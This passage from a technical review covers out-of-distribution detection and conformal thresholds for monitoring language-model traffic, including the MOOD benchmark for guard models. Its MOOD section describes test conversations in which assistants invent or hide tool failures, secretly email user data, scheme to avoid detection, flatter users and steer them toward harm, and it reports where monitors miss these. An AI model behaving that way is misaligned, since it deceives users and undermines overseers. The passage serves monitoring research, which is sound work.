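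The operator also has to choose one sign before knowing what kind of OOD text will arrive. The reversal that helps on HateSpeech would turn Spam's AUROC of 0.742 into 0.258. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, found the same conflict in images. They took the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and held out one at a time as the anomaly. On average across three detectors, AUROC was below 0.5 for 43% of the classes with raw pixels and 50% with learned features, so neither sign works for all the classes.

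The problem has been known in image models since at least 2018, when *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues) reported that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. The paper traced the effect partly to differences in variance. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood, so reversing the sign of the likelihood score would have broken a detector that worked.

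Choosing the sign with separate validation labels is legitimate. When Saghir did so, the average AUROC over the four held-out sets rose from 0.575 to 0.625. But the detector has then used OOD labels, so the fair comparison is with a classifier trained on the same labels. On HateSpeech, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.644, compared with 0.556 for the reversed distance.

A detector can flag texts that are unusually close to the reference mean, as well as those unusually far from it, without any OOD labels. In another of Saghir's tests, with slightly different features, this raised AUROC on HateSpeech only from 0.406 to 0.494, which is about chance level, and lowered AUROC on Spam from 0.831 to 0.691.

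### How common the reversal is

Saghir fixed the features and the direction of the score before looking for the reversal on two more datasets. With toxic comments from Civil Comments as OOD, trajectory radius had an AUROC of 0.467 on the official test set, with a 95% interval from 0.448 to 0.487. An earlier run on the smaller validation set gave 0.478, but its interval included 0.5. With ironic tweets as OOD and other tweets as the reference set, the AUROC was 0.435. A nearest-neighbour distance on the same features did no better, at 0.415, while a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.614. These results extend the reversal beyond hate speech, but the AUROC on Civil Comments is very close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

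None of ten further datasets showed a clear reversal. AUROC was clearly above 0.5 on five of them, including 0.792 on DBPedia topics and 0.711 on prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. Results on the other five were inconclusive. The risk of reversal seems greatest when the OOD texts come from the same kind of source as the reference texts and differ mainly in tone.

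Other scores also rank texts the wrong way round (an AUROC below 0.5), though on different texts. On length-matched Spam, nearest-neighbour distance on ordinary embeddings had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.298 for perplexity. On ToxicChat, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.336, compared with 0.591 for perplexity. An operator therefore can't avoid the problem by relying on one of these scores everywhere.

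All of these models are small. Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, and the repeats used other models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. AUROCs on HateSpeech were below chance for all five models, ranging from 0.395 to 0.452, and the largest model was no better than the smallest. Whether frontier models behave the same way is unknown.

### When the OOD class is in the reference data

An AUROC below 0.5 can also come from a mistake in building the test. Suppose a researcher building a hard near-OOD test for a banking assistant labels requests to dispute a charge as OOD, because they resemble requests the assistant handles. The reference set, computed earlier, still includes vectors for 100 dispute requests. A new dispute request lies close to these vectors and correctly gets a low OOD score, but the test counts it as a miss.

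Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found that a test built from scanned documents wrongly labelled memos as OOD, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data contained them. The detector, which measured how a document's vector changed when parts of the model were switched off, had an AUROC of 0.326. This rose to 0.911 after Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model. The AUROC also rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance.

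Such a leak makes good detectors look bad, which can also make a new method look better than them when it isn't. A new method with an AUROC of 0.75 on the leaked test would seem to beat both distances easily, though each scores above 0.92 without the leak.

Balachandran suspects a leak when a linear classifier trained with labels has an AUROC of at least 0.95 but the better of the two distance scores has one below 0.65. The classifier does well because a model usually learns to separate the classes it trained on. The distance scores do badly because the leaked class is part of their reference data. In experiments with images, the rule detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean tests, on a very hard pair of datasets.

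A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the reference data, refit the detector and test it again. In the 20 image tests, the better distance score had AUROCs of 0.25 to 0.78 with the class in the reference data and 0.81 to 1.00 without it. This check doesn't require retraining the model, but a fine-tuned model may still treat the class as familiar because it trained on it. Testing truly new classes therefore requires repeating the fine-tuning without them, unless the model is pretrained and unmodified.

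The evidence for text is limited. The real leak was in scanned documents, and all the deliberate ones were in images. Balachandran used text only in tests without a leak, and the rule raised no false alarm in six of them, including a hard one with newsgroup posts about Mac hardware. Nobody has measured how often the rule would catch a leak in text. Even for the scanned memos, it worked in only two of five runs when applied to the model's ordinary embeddings.

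The leak is probably rare when the reference and OOD texts come from different datasets. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets and found it in none of them. The risk is greater when a researcher splits one dataset by class, as in many near-OOD tests.

The labelled classifier helps to explain a low score:

| Labelled classifier | Distance score | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | Below 0.65 | The OOD class may be in the reference data |
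| Clearly above 0.5, but below 0.95 | Below 0.5 | The OOD texts may vary less than the reference texts |
| About 0.5 | About 0.5 | The features contain little that a linear classifier can use |

### A checklist for a published table

1. Find the average length of the in-distribution and OOD texts. If the paper doesn't give it, compute it from the public datasets. A ratio of 2 is enough to make a high AUROC suspect.
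2. Look for a length-only baseline. If it scores 0.88 and the new detector 0.91, most of the result may be length.
3. Look for a length-matched result, and check how many texts remain and how wide the interval is. An AUROC from 18 texts of each kind settles very little.
4. If the detector predicts wrong answers, check how the study graded them. Word overlap tends to mark long answers as wrong, so ask for results with another grader that people have checked.
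5. Check when the researchers fixed the direction of the score. If they chose it separately for each test set, using the test labels, replace every AUROC A in the table with "either A or 1 − A".
6. Read the results for each dataset separately, since an average can hide a backward ranking.
7. Look for a linear classifier trained with labels on the same features. A high AUROC for this classifier doesn't count as evidence that a label-free score works.
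8. Check whether any OOD class was in the model's fine-tuning data or the detector's reference data. If the paper doesn't say, refit the detector without that class.
9. Check that the test used the model and settings the operator will use. In Althoubi's combined predictor for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer counted as evidence that it was right with reasoning turned off, and as evidence that it was wrong with reasoning turned on.

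## Setting the threshold and running the detector beside a safety classifier

An operator can set a detector's threshold using only legitimate traffic, by measuring what share of it the detector would flag. This share is the false-alarm rate, which most papers call the false positive rate. Estimating how many OOD texts the detector will catch requires OOD examples.

### Choosing the threshold from legitimate texts

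1. Set aside legitimate texts that played no part in fitting the detector or choosing its settings. These form the calibration set.
2. Score them with the finished detector.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α, such as 1%.
4. Put the threshold at the score that only a share α of the calibration texts exceed.

With 1,000 calibration texts and a 1% target, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which ten texts exceed. The calibration texts must be new to the detector because it often gives lower scores to texts it has learned from. A threshold based on those scores would be too low and would flag too many legitimate requests.

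### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods turn a finite calibration set into a guarantee about false alarms. For a new text x with OOD score s(x) and n calibration texts, the detector computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flags the text if p(x) ≤ α. If 3 of 99 calibration texts score at least as high as the new text, p is 4/100, or 0.04. The detector flags the text at a 5% target but not at a 1% target.

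The guarantee assumes that the new legitimate text and the calibration texts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new text's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of being in the top five is 5%. Ties can only lower that chance. The guarantee holds for any detector, so even one that outputs random numbers would keep its false alarms to 5%. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false alarms places no limit on how many unsafe texts get through.

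With n calibration texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with a 1% false-positive target can never flag anything if it has fewer than 99 calibration texts.

Even with enough texts, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, and an operator has just one. With 100 texts and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest calibration score. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds 2% if all 100 texts fall in the lowest 98% of legitimate scores, which happens with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that for n texts and a target rate α, if scores have no ties, the actual rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. Even with 1,600 texts and a 1% target, the actual rate exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets.

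With 1,600 calibration texts, the usual rule flags a new text if at most 15 calibration scores are at least as high as its own. A stricter threshold of at most 9 gives the operator about 95% confidence that the true false-positive rate is no more than 1%, but the detector misses more OOD texts.

The same variation affects published results. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, point out that a finite test set can make a detector look better than it is. They propose versions of AUROC and FPR95 that, with a chosen probability, do not overstate the detector's performance.

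### Scores with only a few values

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked two language models to state the probability that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. A threshold chosen on validation data for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a 4.0% rate for Claude on the test emails. The validation data included 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain the difference. A likely cause is that the rule flagged emails exactly at the threshold as well as those above it, which matters when many emails share the same score.

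A conformal threshold reduced Claude's false-alarm rate to 0.8%, while recall, the share of unwanted emails caught, fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4% because its ratings took too few distinct values, so the next available threshold was much stricter than necessary. Averaging three ratings per email produced more distinct values and raised GPT-4o's recall to 73.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. An operator who uses a model's stated confidence as an OOD score should expect the same problem.

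### What breaks the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when legitimate traffic changes. Bista and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned BERT on legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on those from another collection. With a 1% target, the false-alarm rate was 2.1%. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If this distance between the old and new legitimate texts is 0.05, a 1% target guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that a related guarantee, about the factual accuracy of answers, also often failed when the calibration data came from another distribution.

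The way an operator collects calibration texts can break the guarantee too. If the operator uses only requests that the previous detector accepted, the strangest legitimate requests are missing, so the new threshold is too low. Changing the model, the prompt or the layer after calibration also invalidates the threshold, because the new scores are on a different scale.

### SCOPE, a gate that works before generation

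Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a conformal threshold to reject unsupported requests before a model starts its answer. The method reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token and has four steps:

1. At every layer, train a linear classifier to separate legitimate requests from a development set of OOD texts.
2. Keep the layer whose classifier has the highest AUROC on held-out development texts.
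3. Set the threshold on separate legitimate requests, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%.
4. Monitor the stream of decisions for more rejections than legitimate traffic should produce.

Step 4 uses a running product that starts at 1. If ε is the allowed rejection rate and p₁ is a higher rate chosen in advance, each rejection multiplies the product by p₁/ε and each acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.30, these factors are 6 and about 0.74. If each request has at most a 5% chance of rejection, regardless of what came before it, the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The operator can therefore check the product after every request without increasing the chance of a false alert.

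Three rejections in a row raise the product to 216, which triggers an alert. If the gate rejects 30% of requests, an alert takes about 14 requests. But at a rejection rate of 10%, twice the allowed rate, the product tends to shrink, so an alert is unlikely. Choosing p₁ = 0.10 changes the factors to 2 and 0.95, and an alert at the 10% rate then takes about 220 requests. An operator who worries about slow drift should choose a small p₁.

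On five tests with Llama 2 7B, the linear gate had AUROCs from 0.958 to 1.000, compared with 0.671 to 1.000 for Mahalanobis distance. This comparison favours the gate because only the gate was trained on OOD texts. A second set of tests, in which both scores use the layer that SCOPE selected, is more informative because it also shows how many texts each score rejected at its conformal threshold.

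| Legitimate texts | Test texts | Linear gate, AUROC | Linear gate, rejected | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Translation data | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | MNLI sentence pairs | 0.75 | 40% | 0.84 | 0% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98 | 94% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45 | 4% | 0.70 | 18% |
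| Banking requests | Paraphrases with the same intents | 0.60 | 13% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50 | 6% | 0.50 | 5% |

In the second row, Mahalanobis distance ranked most sentence pairs above most newsgroup posts, but enough posts scored even higher that the threshold rejected none of the pairs. Both scores did badly in the fourth row, which is the closest to what a banking assistant needs. The linear gate had scored 0.958 on Banking77 in the first comparison, perhaps because its OOD training texts covered the same intents as that test.

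The fifth row covers requests that the service should accept, reworded by Qwen2.5 14B. Mahalanobis distance rejected all of them. If an operator's customers use writing assistants, the detector could reject many legitimate requests. Adding reworded requests to the reference and calibration sets should help.

Measured false-alarm rates met the 5% target on four of the five datasets, ranging from 1.1% to 4.5%, but reached 8.6% on the fifth, CLINC150's banking requests. Such exceptions are possible because the guarantee holds on average. The gate added 1.5% to the 9.6 milliseconds the model took to process a prompt. It requires access to the internals of either the target model or an open model that processes the same requests.

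### MOOD, a benchmark of unseen failures

Operators often run a safety classifier, or guard model, that reads each conversation and estimates whether it is unsafe. A guard model can miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training data. An OOD detector may catch some of these because the conversations look unfamiliar. This is difficult to test with existing guard models because developers have trained them on huge collections of known harms.

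*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by training new guard models on deliberately restricted data. Its benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations for training assistants. A language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harm, and another model graded them. MOOD also includes 533,620 examples of ordinary instruction following.

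Seven test sets cover failures that the training data leaves out:

- **Jailbreaks:** 583 conversations in which the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **Missing tools:** 1,458 conversations in which the assistant invents a tool or hides a tool's failure. In one, the software returns an error and the assistant announces that the user's playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool calls:** 1,488 conversations in which the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to somebody.
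- **Insecure code:** 1,998 programming answers with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** 1,006 conversations in which the assistant's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** 2,203 conversations in which the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** 1,499 conversations in which the assistant subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour.

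Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the guard model's training data for these failures. It flagged each failure in less than 3% of conversations, except controlling behaviour, which it flagged in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to its mistakes. The failures are unseen only in the safety training, since the models' pretraining data surely contains insecure code and flattery.

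### Joining the classifier and the OOD score

The guard model is a pretrained model, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, with an added classifier. The perplexity detector is a second copy, fine-tuned to predict safe conversations. The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's last-layer hidden state at the final token, with the safe training conversations as its reference set. A weighted sum joins the two kinds of score:

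combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

Suppose two conversations both have a guard score of −3 but Mahalanobis distances of 60 and 90. With λ = 0.05, their combined scores are 0 and 1.5. A threshold of 1 would flag only the second, whereas the guard score alone could not separate them. When Feng and colleagues use both OOD detectors, they first put the two scores on a common scale and average them.

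λ is set to the largest value that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, which keeps the seven unseen failures out of the tuning. The threshold is then set so that 1% of safe, familiar conversations exceed it. The safe test set has 2,160 conversations, so the threshold depends on the 22 with the highest scores. The 1% is measured on the same conversations used to set the threshold, so the rate on new traffic could be higher.

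These detectors read the internals of the monitoring models and need only the conversation text from the target, so an operator can run them beside a closed model. However, the OOD score reflects how unfamiliar the text is to the monitor rather than to the target.

### How much the OOD detectors add

The table gives recall at a 1% false-alarm rate with Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure | Guard | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Prompted uncertainty alone |
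|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 4.6% |
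| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 32.4% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 10.3% |
| Average of the seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 7.1% |

The published averages include the eighth row, which covers familiar harms, so they overstate recall on unseen failures. Without that row, adding both detectors raises average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger than the published one, but the final recall is lower.

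Most of the improvement is on jailbreaks and scheming. All the methods failed on insecure code and on the two kinds of deception about tools. The best result on any of these three was 14.7% on hidden tool calls, from a model prompted to rate how well each conversation followed a set of rules. Adding perplexity made the guard model worse on both kinds of tool deception. A false claim that a playlist is ready consists of ordinary words, so it hardly raises the conversation's perplexity. Sycophantic answers contain many improbable flattering words, so perplexity helped more there.

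Feng and colleagues also plotted the guard model's hidden states for Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations fell mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near that line, so Mahalanobis distance added less, relative to the guard model's recall, than it did for the tool and code conversations, which lay further away.

Prompted uncertainty, in which a model rates its confidence that a conversation is acceptable, did poorly alone. It caught nothing with three of the six models tested, presumably because more than 1% of safe conversations shared the worst rating, which would leave no usable threshold. Adding it to the guard model still raised that model's published average to 41.2%. Taking the highest score from five guard models did not help, with an average of 37.1%, because the five classified conversations in nearly the same way.

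Mahalanobis distance worked much better with the fine-tuned guard model's final-token hidden state than with averaged token vectors from the unmodified Gemma model. The averaged vectors raised the published average only from 38.8% to 39.3%. An unmodified model is still a good first choice for detecting off-topic requests.

The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the guard model caught 33.7% on average, and the three combinations caught between 34.9% and 36.0%. At 2%, the guard model caught 44.1%, and the combination with Mahalanobis distance caught 56.3%. The 1% averages published alongside these figures are one to two points lower for the two combinations that use Mahalanobis distance, so small differences between methods mean little.

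### Better detectors or more training data

Qwen2.5 1.5B with both OOD detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% averaged by a guard model 20 times larger. Feng and colleagues conclude that OOD detection should be a standard part of monitoring. But the small model's advantage doesn't hold for Gemma, where the 2B model with both detectors averaged 34.8% and the 27B guard model alone averaged 40.4%.

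More varied training data raised average recall more than adding both detectors did. Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on the original data plus six of the seven test sets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each set. Recall averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, but recall on insecure code was only 1.9%. Some of the gain comes from similarity between test sets, since training on one kind of deception about tools helps the model detect the other. An operator who has examples of several failures should train the guard model on them first, then add an OOD detector to catch failures it still misses.

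### The false alarms on Swahili

OOD detectors also flag harmless conversations that look unfamiliar. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the same thresholds.

| Method | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + prompted uncertainty | 1.1% |
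| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis reference data reduced the rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can have a large effect because Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation in a direction by the reference data's variance in that direction, and a few unusual texts can greatly increase a very small variance. For example, if 40,000 reference texts have a variance of 0.0001 in one direction and Swahili texts deviate by 1, that deviation adds 10,000 to the squared distance. Adding 20 Swahili texts raises the variance by about 20/40,000, or 0.0005, to 0.0006, and the same deviation then adds only about 1,700.

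With this repair, an operator can remove most false alarms of a known kind using very few examples, but the false alarm rate is still more than seven times the 1% target. The result also doesn't show that the monitor is safe to use in Swahili, because recall was measured on the original seven test sets, none of which tests harmful Swahili. In the example, a harmful Swahili text that deviates in the same direction gets the same reduction in its score, so catching it depends mainly on the guard model.

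The guard model may well miss harmful prompts in Swahili. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured how strongly models' hidden states signal refusal when prompts are harmful. For Swahili and three other African languages, the signal was less than 10% as strong as in English for most combinations of language and model. The guard model's 0% false-alarm rate may therefore mean only that it rarely flags anything in Swahili.

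Adding only harmless Swahili to the guard model's own training data could make this worse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn a false association between a language and a label unless the language appears in both safe and unsafe examples. An operator should also collect harmful Swahili conversations, use some to train the guard model and keep the rest for testing.

Some OOD detectors have this problem less than others. Ganguly and colleagues report that their detector, fitted only to safe English prompts, worked in more than 14 languages. Its general-purpose text embeddings may place translations closer together than a guard model trained on English does.

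### One hundred harmful conversations in a million

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. At the published average recall of 45.7%, it also flags about 46 of the harmful ones and misses 54, so about one flag in 220 is correct. If all 100 harmful conversations were split equally among the seven unseen kinds, the monitor would catch about 39.

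The guard model alone would catch about 39 of the original 100 with the same number of false alarms, so the OOD detectors find about seven more. Reviewing every flag at two minutes each would take about 335 hours. Unfamiliar but harmless traffic adds to the review time. If 10,000 of the conversations were harmless Swahili, the unrepaired Mahalanobis combination would flag 9,840 of them, nearly doubling the workload.

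For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0046%. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 21,700 calibration texts, and recall would almost certainly be much lower. It is more practical to have a stronger model check the 10,000 flagged conversations and send people only those it also flags. The operator should test the stronger model on flagged conversations, because both it and the detector may wrongly flag strange but harmless texts.

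### What to do with a flag

The action should depend on which score caused the flag. A high guard score suggests harm, while a high OOD score with a low guard score suggests only that the monitor is unreliable on that input. The weighted sum hides this difference, so the system should keep both scores.

- **Abstain** when the request is unfamiliar but shows no sign of harm. The service can ask the user to rephrase, state what it can help with, or pass the request to another system.
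- **Escalate** when the guard score is high, or when the conversation involves actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The system should hold the answer or the tool call until a stronger model or a person has checked it.
- **Log** every flag with both scores, the threshold, the model versions and the reviewer's decision. A random sample of unflagged conversations also needs review, since flags alone can't reveal what the monitor misses.

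Unlike SCOPE, MOOD's monitors also read the answer, so they can protect the user only if the service withholds it until the check finishes.

Bista and colleagues use the conformal p-value to decide how to handle each email. Emails with p above 0.10 pass automatically, those from 0.01 to 0.10 go to an analyst, and those from 0.005 to 0.01 go to a specialist. The system blocks the rest, but staff can reverse the block. Under exchangeability, at most 10% of legitimate emails trigger any action and at most 0.5% trigger a block. For a million conversations, the 10% limit allows up to 100,000 interventions, so a large service needs stricter cut-offs or an automatic first check.

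### Refreshing the reference set

A reference set has to change as the service and its users change. The easiest way to update it is to add all recent traffic that the monitor accepted, but this also adds the harmful conversations it missed, which makes later conversations of the same kind look more familiar. An attacker could exploit this by sending slightly stranger requests each week.

Harmful texts in the calibration set tend to have high scores, so they push the threshold up. If the ten highest scores among 1,000 calibration texts belong to harmful conversations, a 1% threshold will be at or above almost every legitimate score, and the detector will miss any harmful text that scores below it.

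*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) tested ways to clean a calibration set. In six image tests, outliers made up 3% of the calibration set and the target false-alarm rate was 1%. Leaving the outliers in lowered the average false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but the detector missed many outliers as a result. Deleting the highest-scoring 3% without checking them raised the rate to 2.7%, because this also removed legitimate items. Having people label only the 50 highest-scoring items and deleting the confirmed outliers gave a rate of 1.0% and 52% more detections than leaving the outliers in. Labelling 50 random items and calibrating on the clean ones detected nothing, because 50 items are too few for a 1% target.

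The theory behind the 50 labels requires at least 4,999 calibration items for a 1% target, although the method also worked in tests that didn't meet this requirement. The theory also assumes that outliers usually score higher than legitimate items. Harmful requests in ordinary wording don't, and on some kinds of text outliers score lower than legitimate items, so an operator also has to check texts with low scores.

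For a text service, a refresh could follow these steps:

1. Collect flagged texts that reviewers judged harmless, along with a random sample of accepted ones. Remove near-duplicates and limit how many come from one account.
2. Run the current guard model on all of them. Have people read the 50 with the highest OOD scores, everything the guard model suspects, and a random sample of the rest.
3. Divide the approved texts between the reference set and the calibration set, with no text in both.
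4. Refit the detector, freeze it and set a new threshold on the calibration set.
5. Test the result on a fixed collection of harmful conversations, including harmful examples of every language or topic just added. If recall falls, restore the previous version and find out which additions caused it.

Steps 4 and 5 are also necessary after any change to the monitoring model or its prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of tool calls by AI agents, recommends measuring how far current traffic has shifted from the calibration data. It recommends recalibrating when the shift nears the point where the error rate at the old threshold would exceed the allowed limit.
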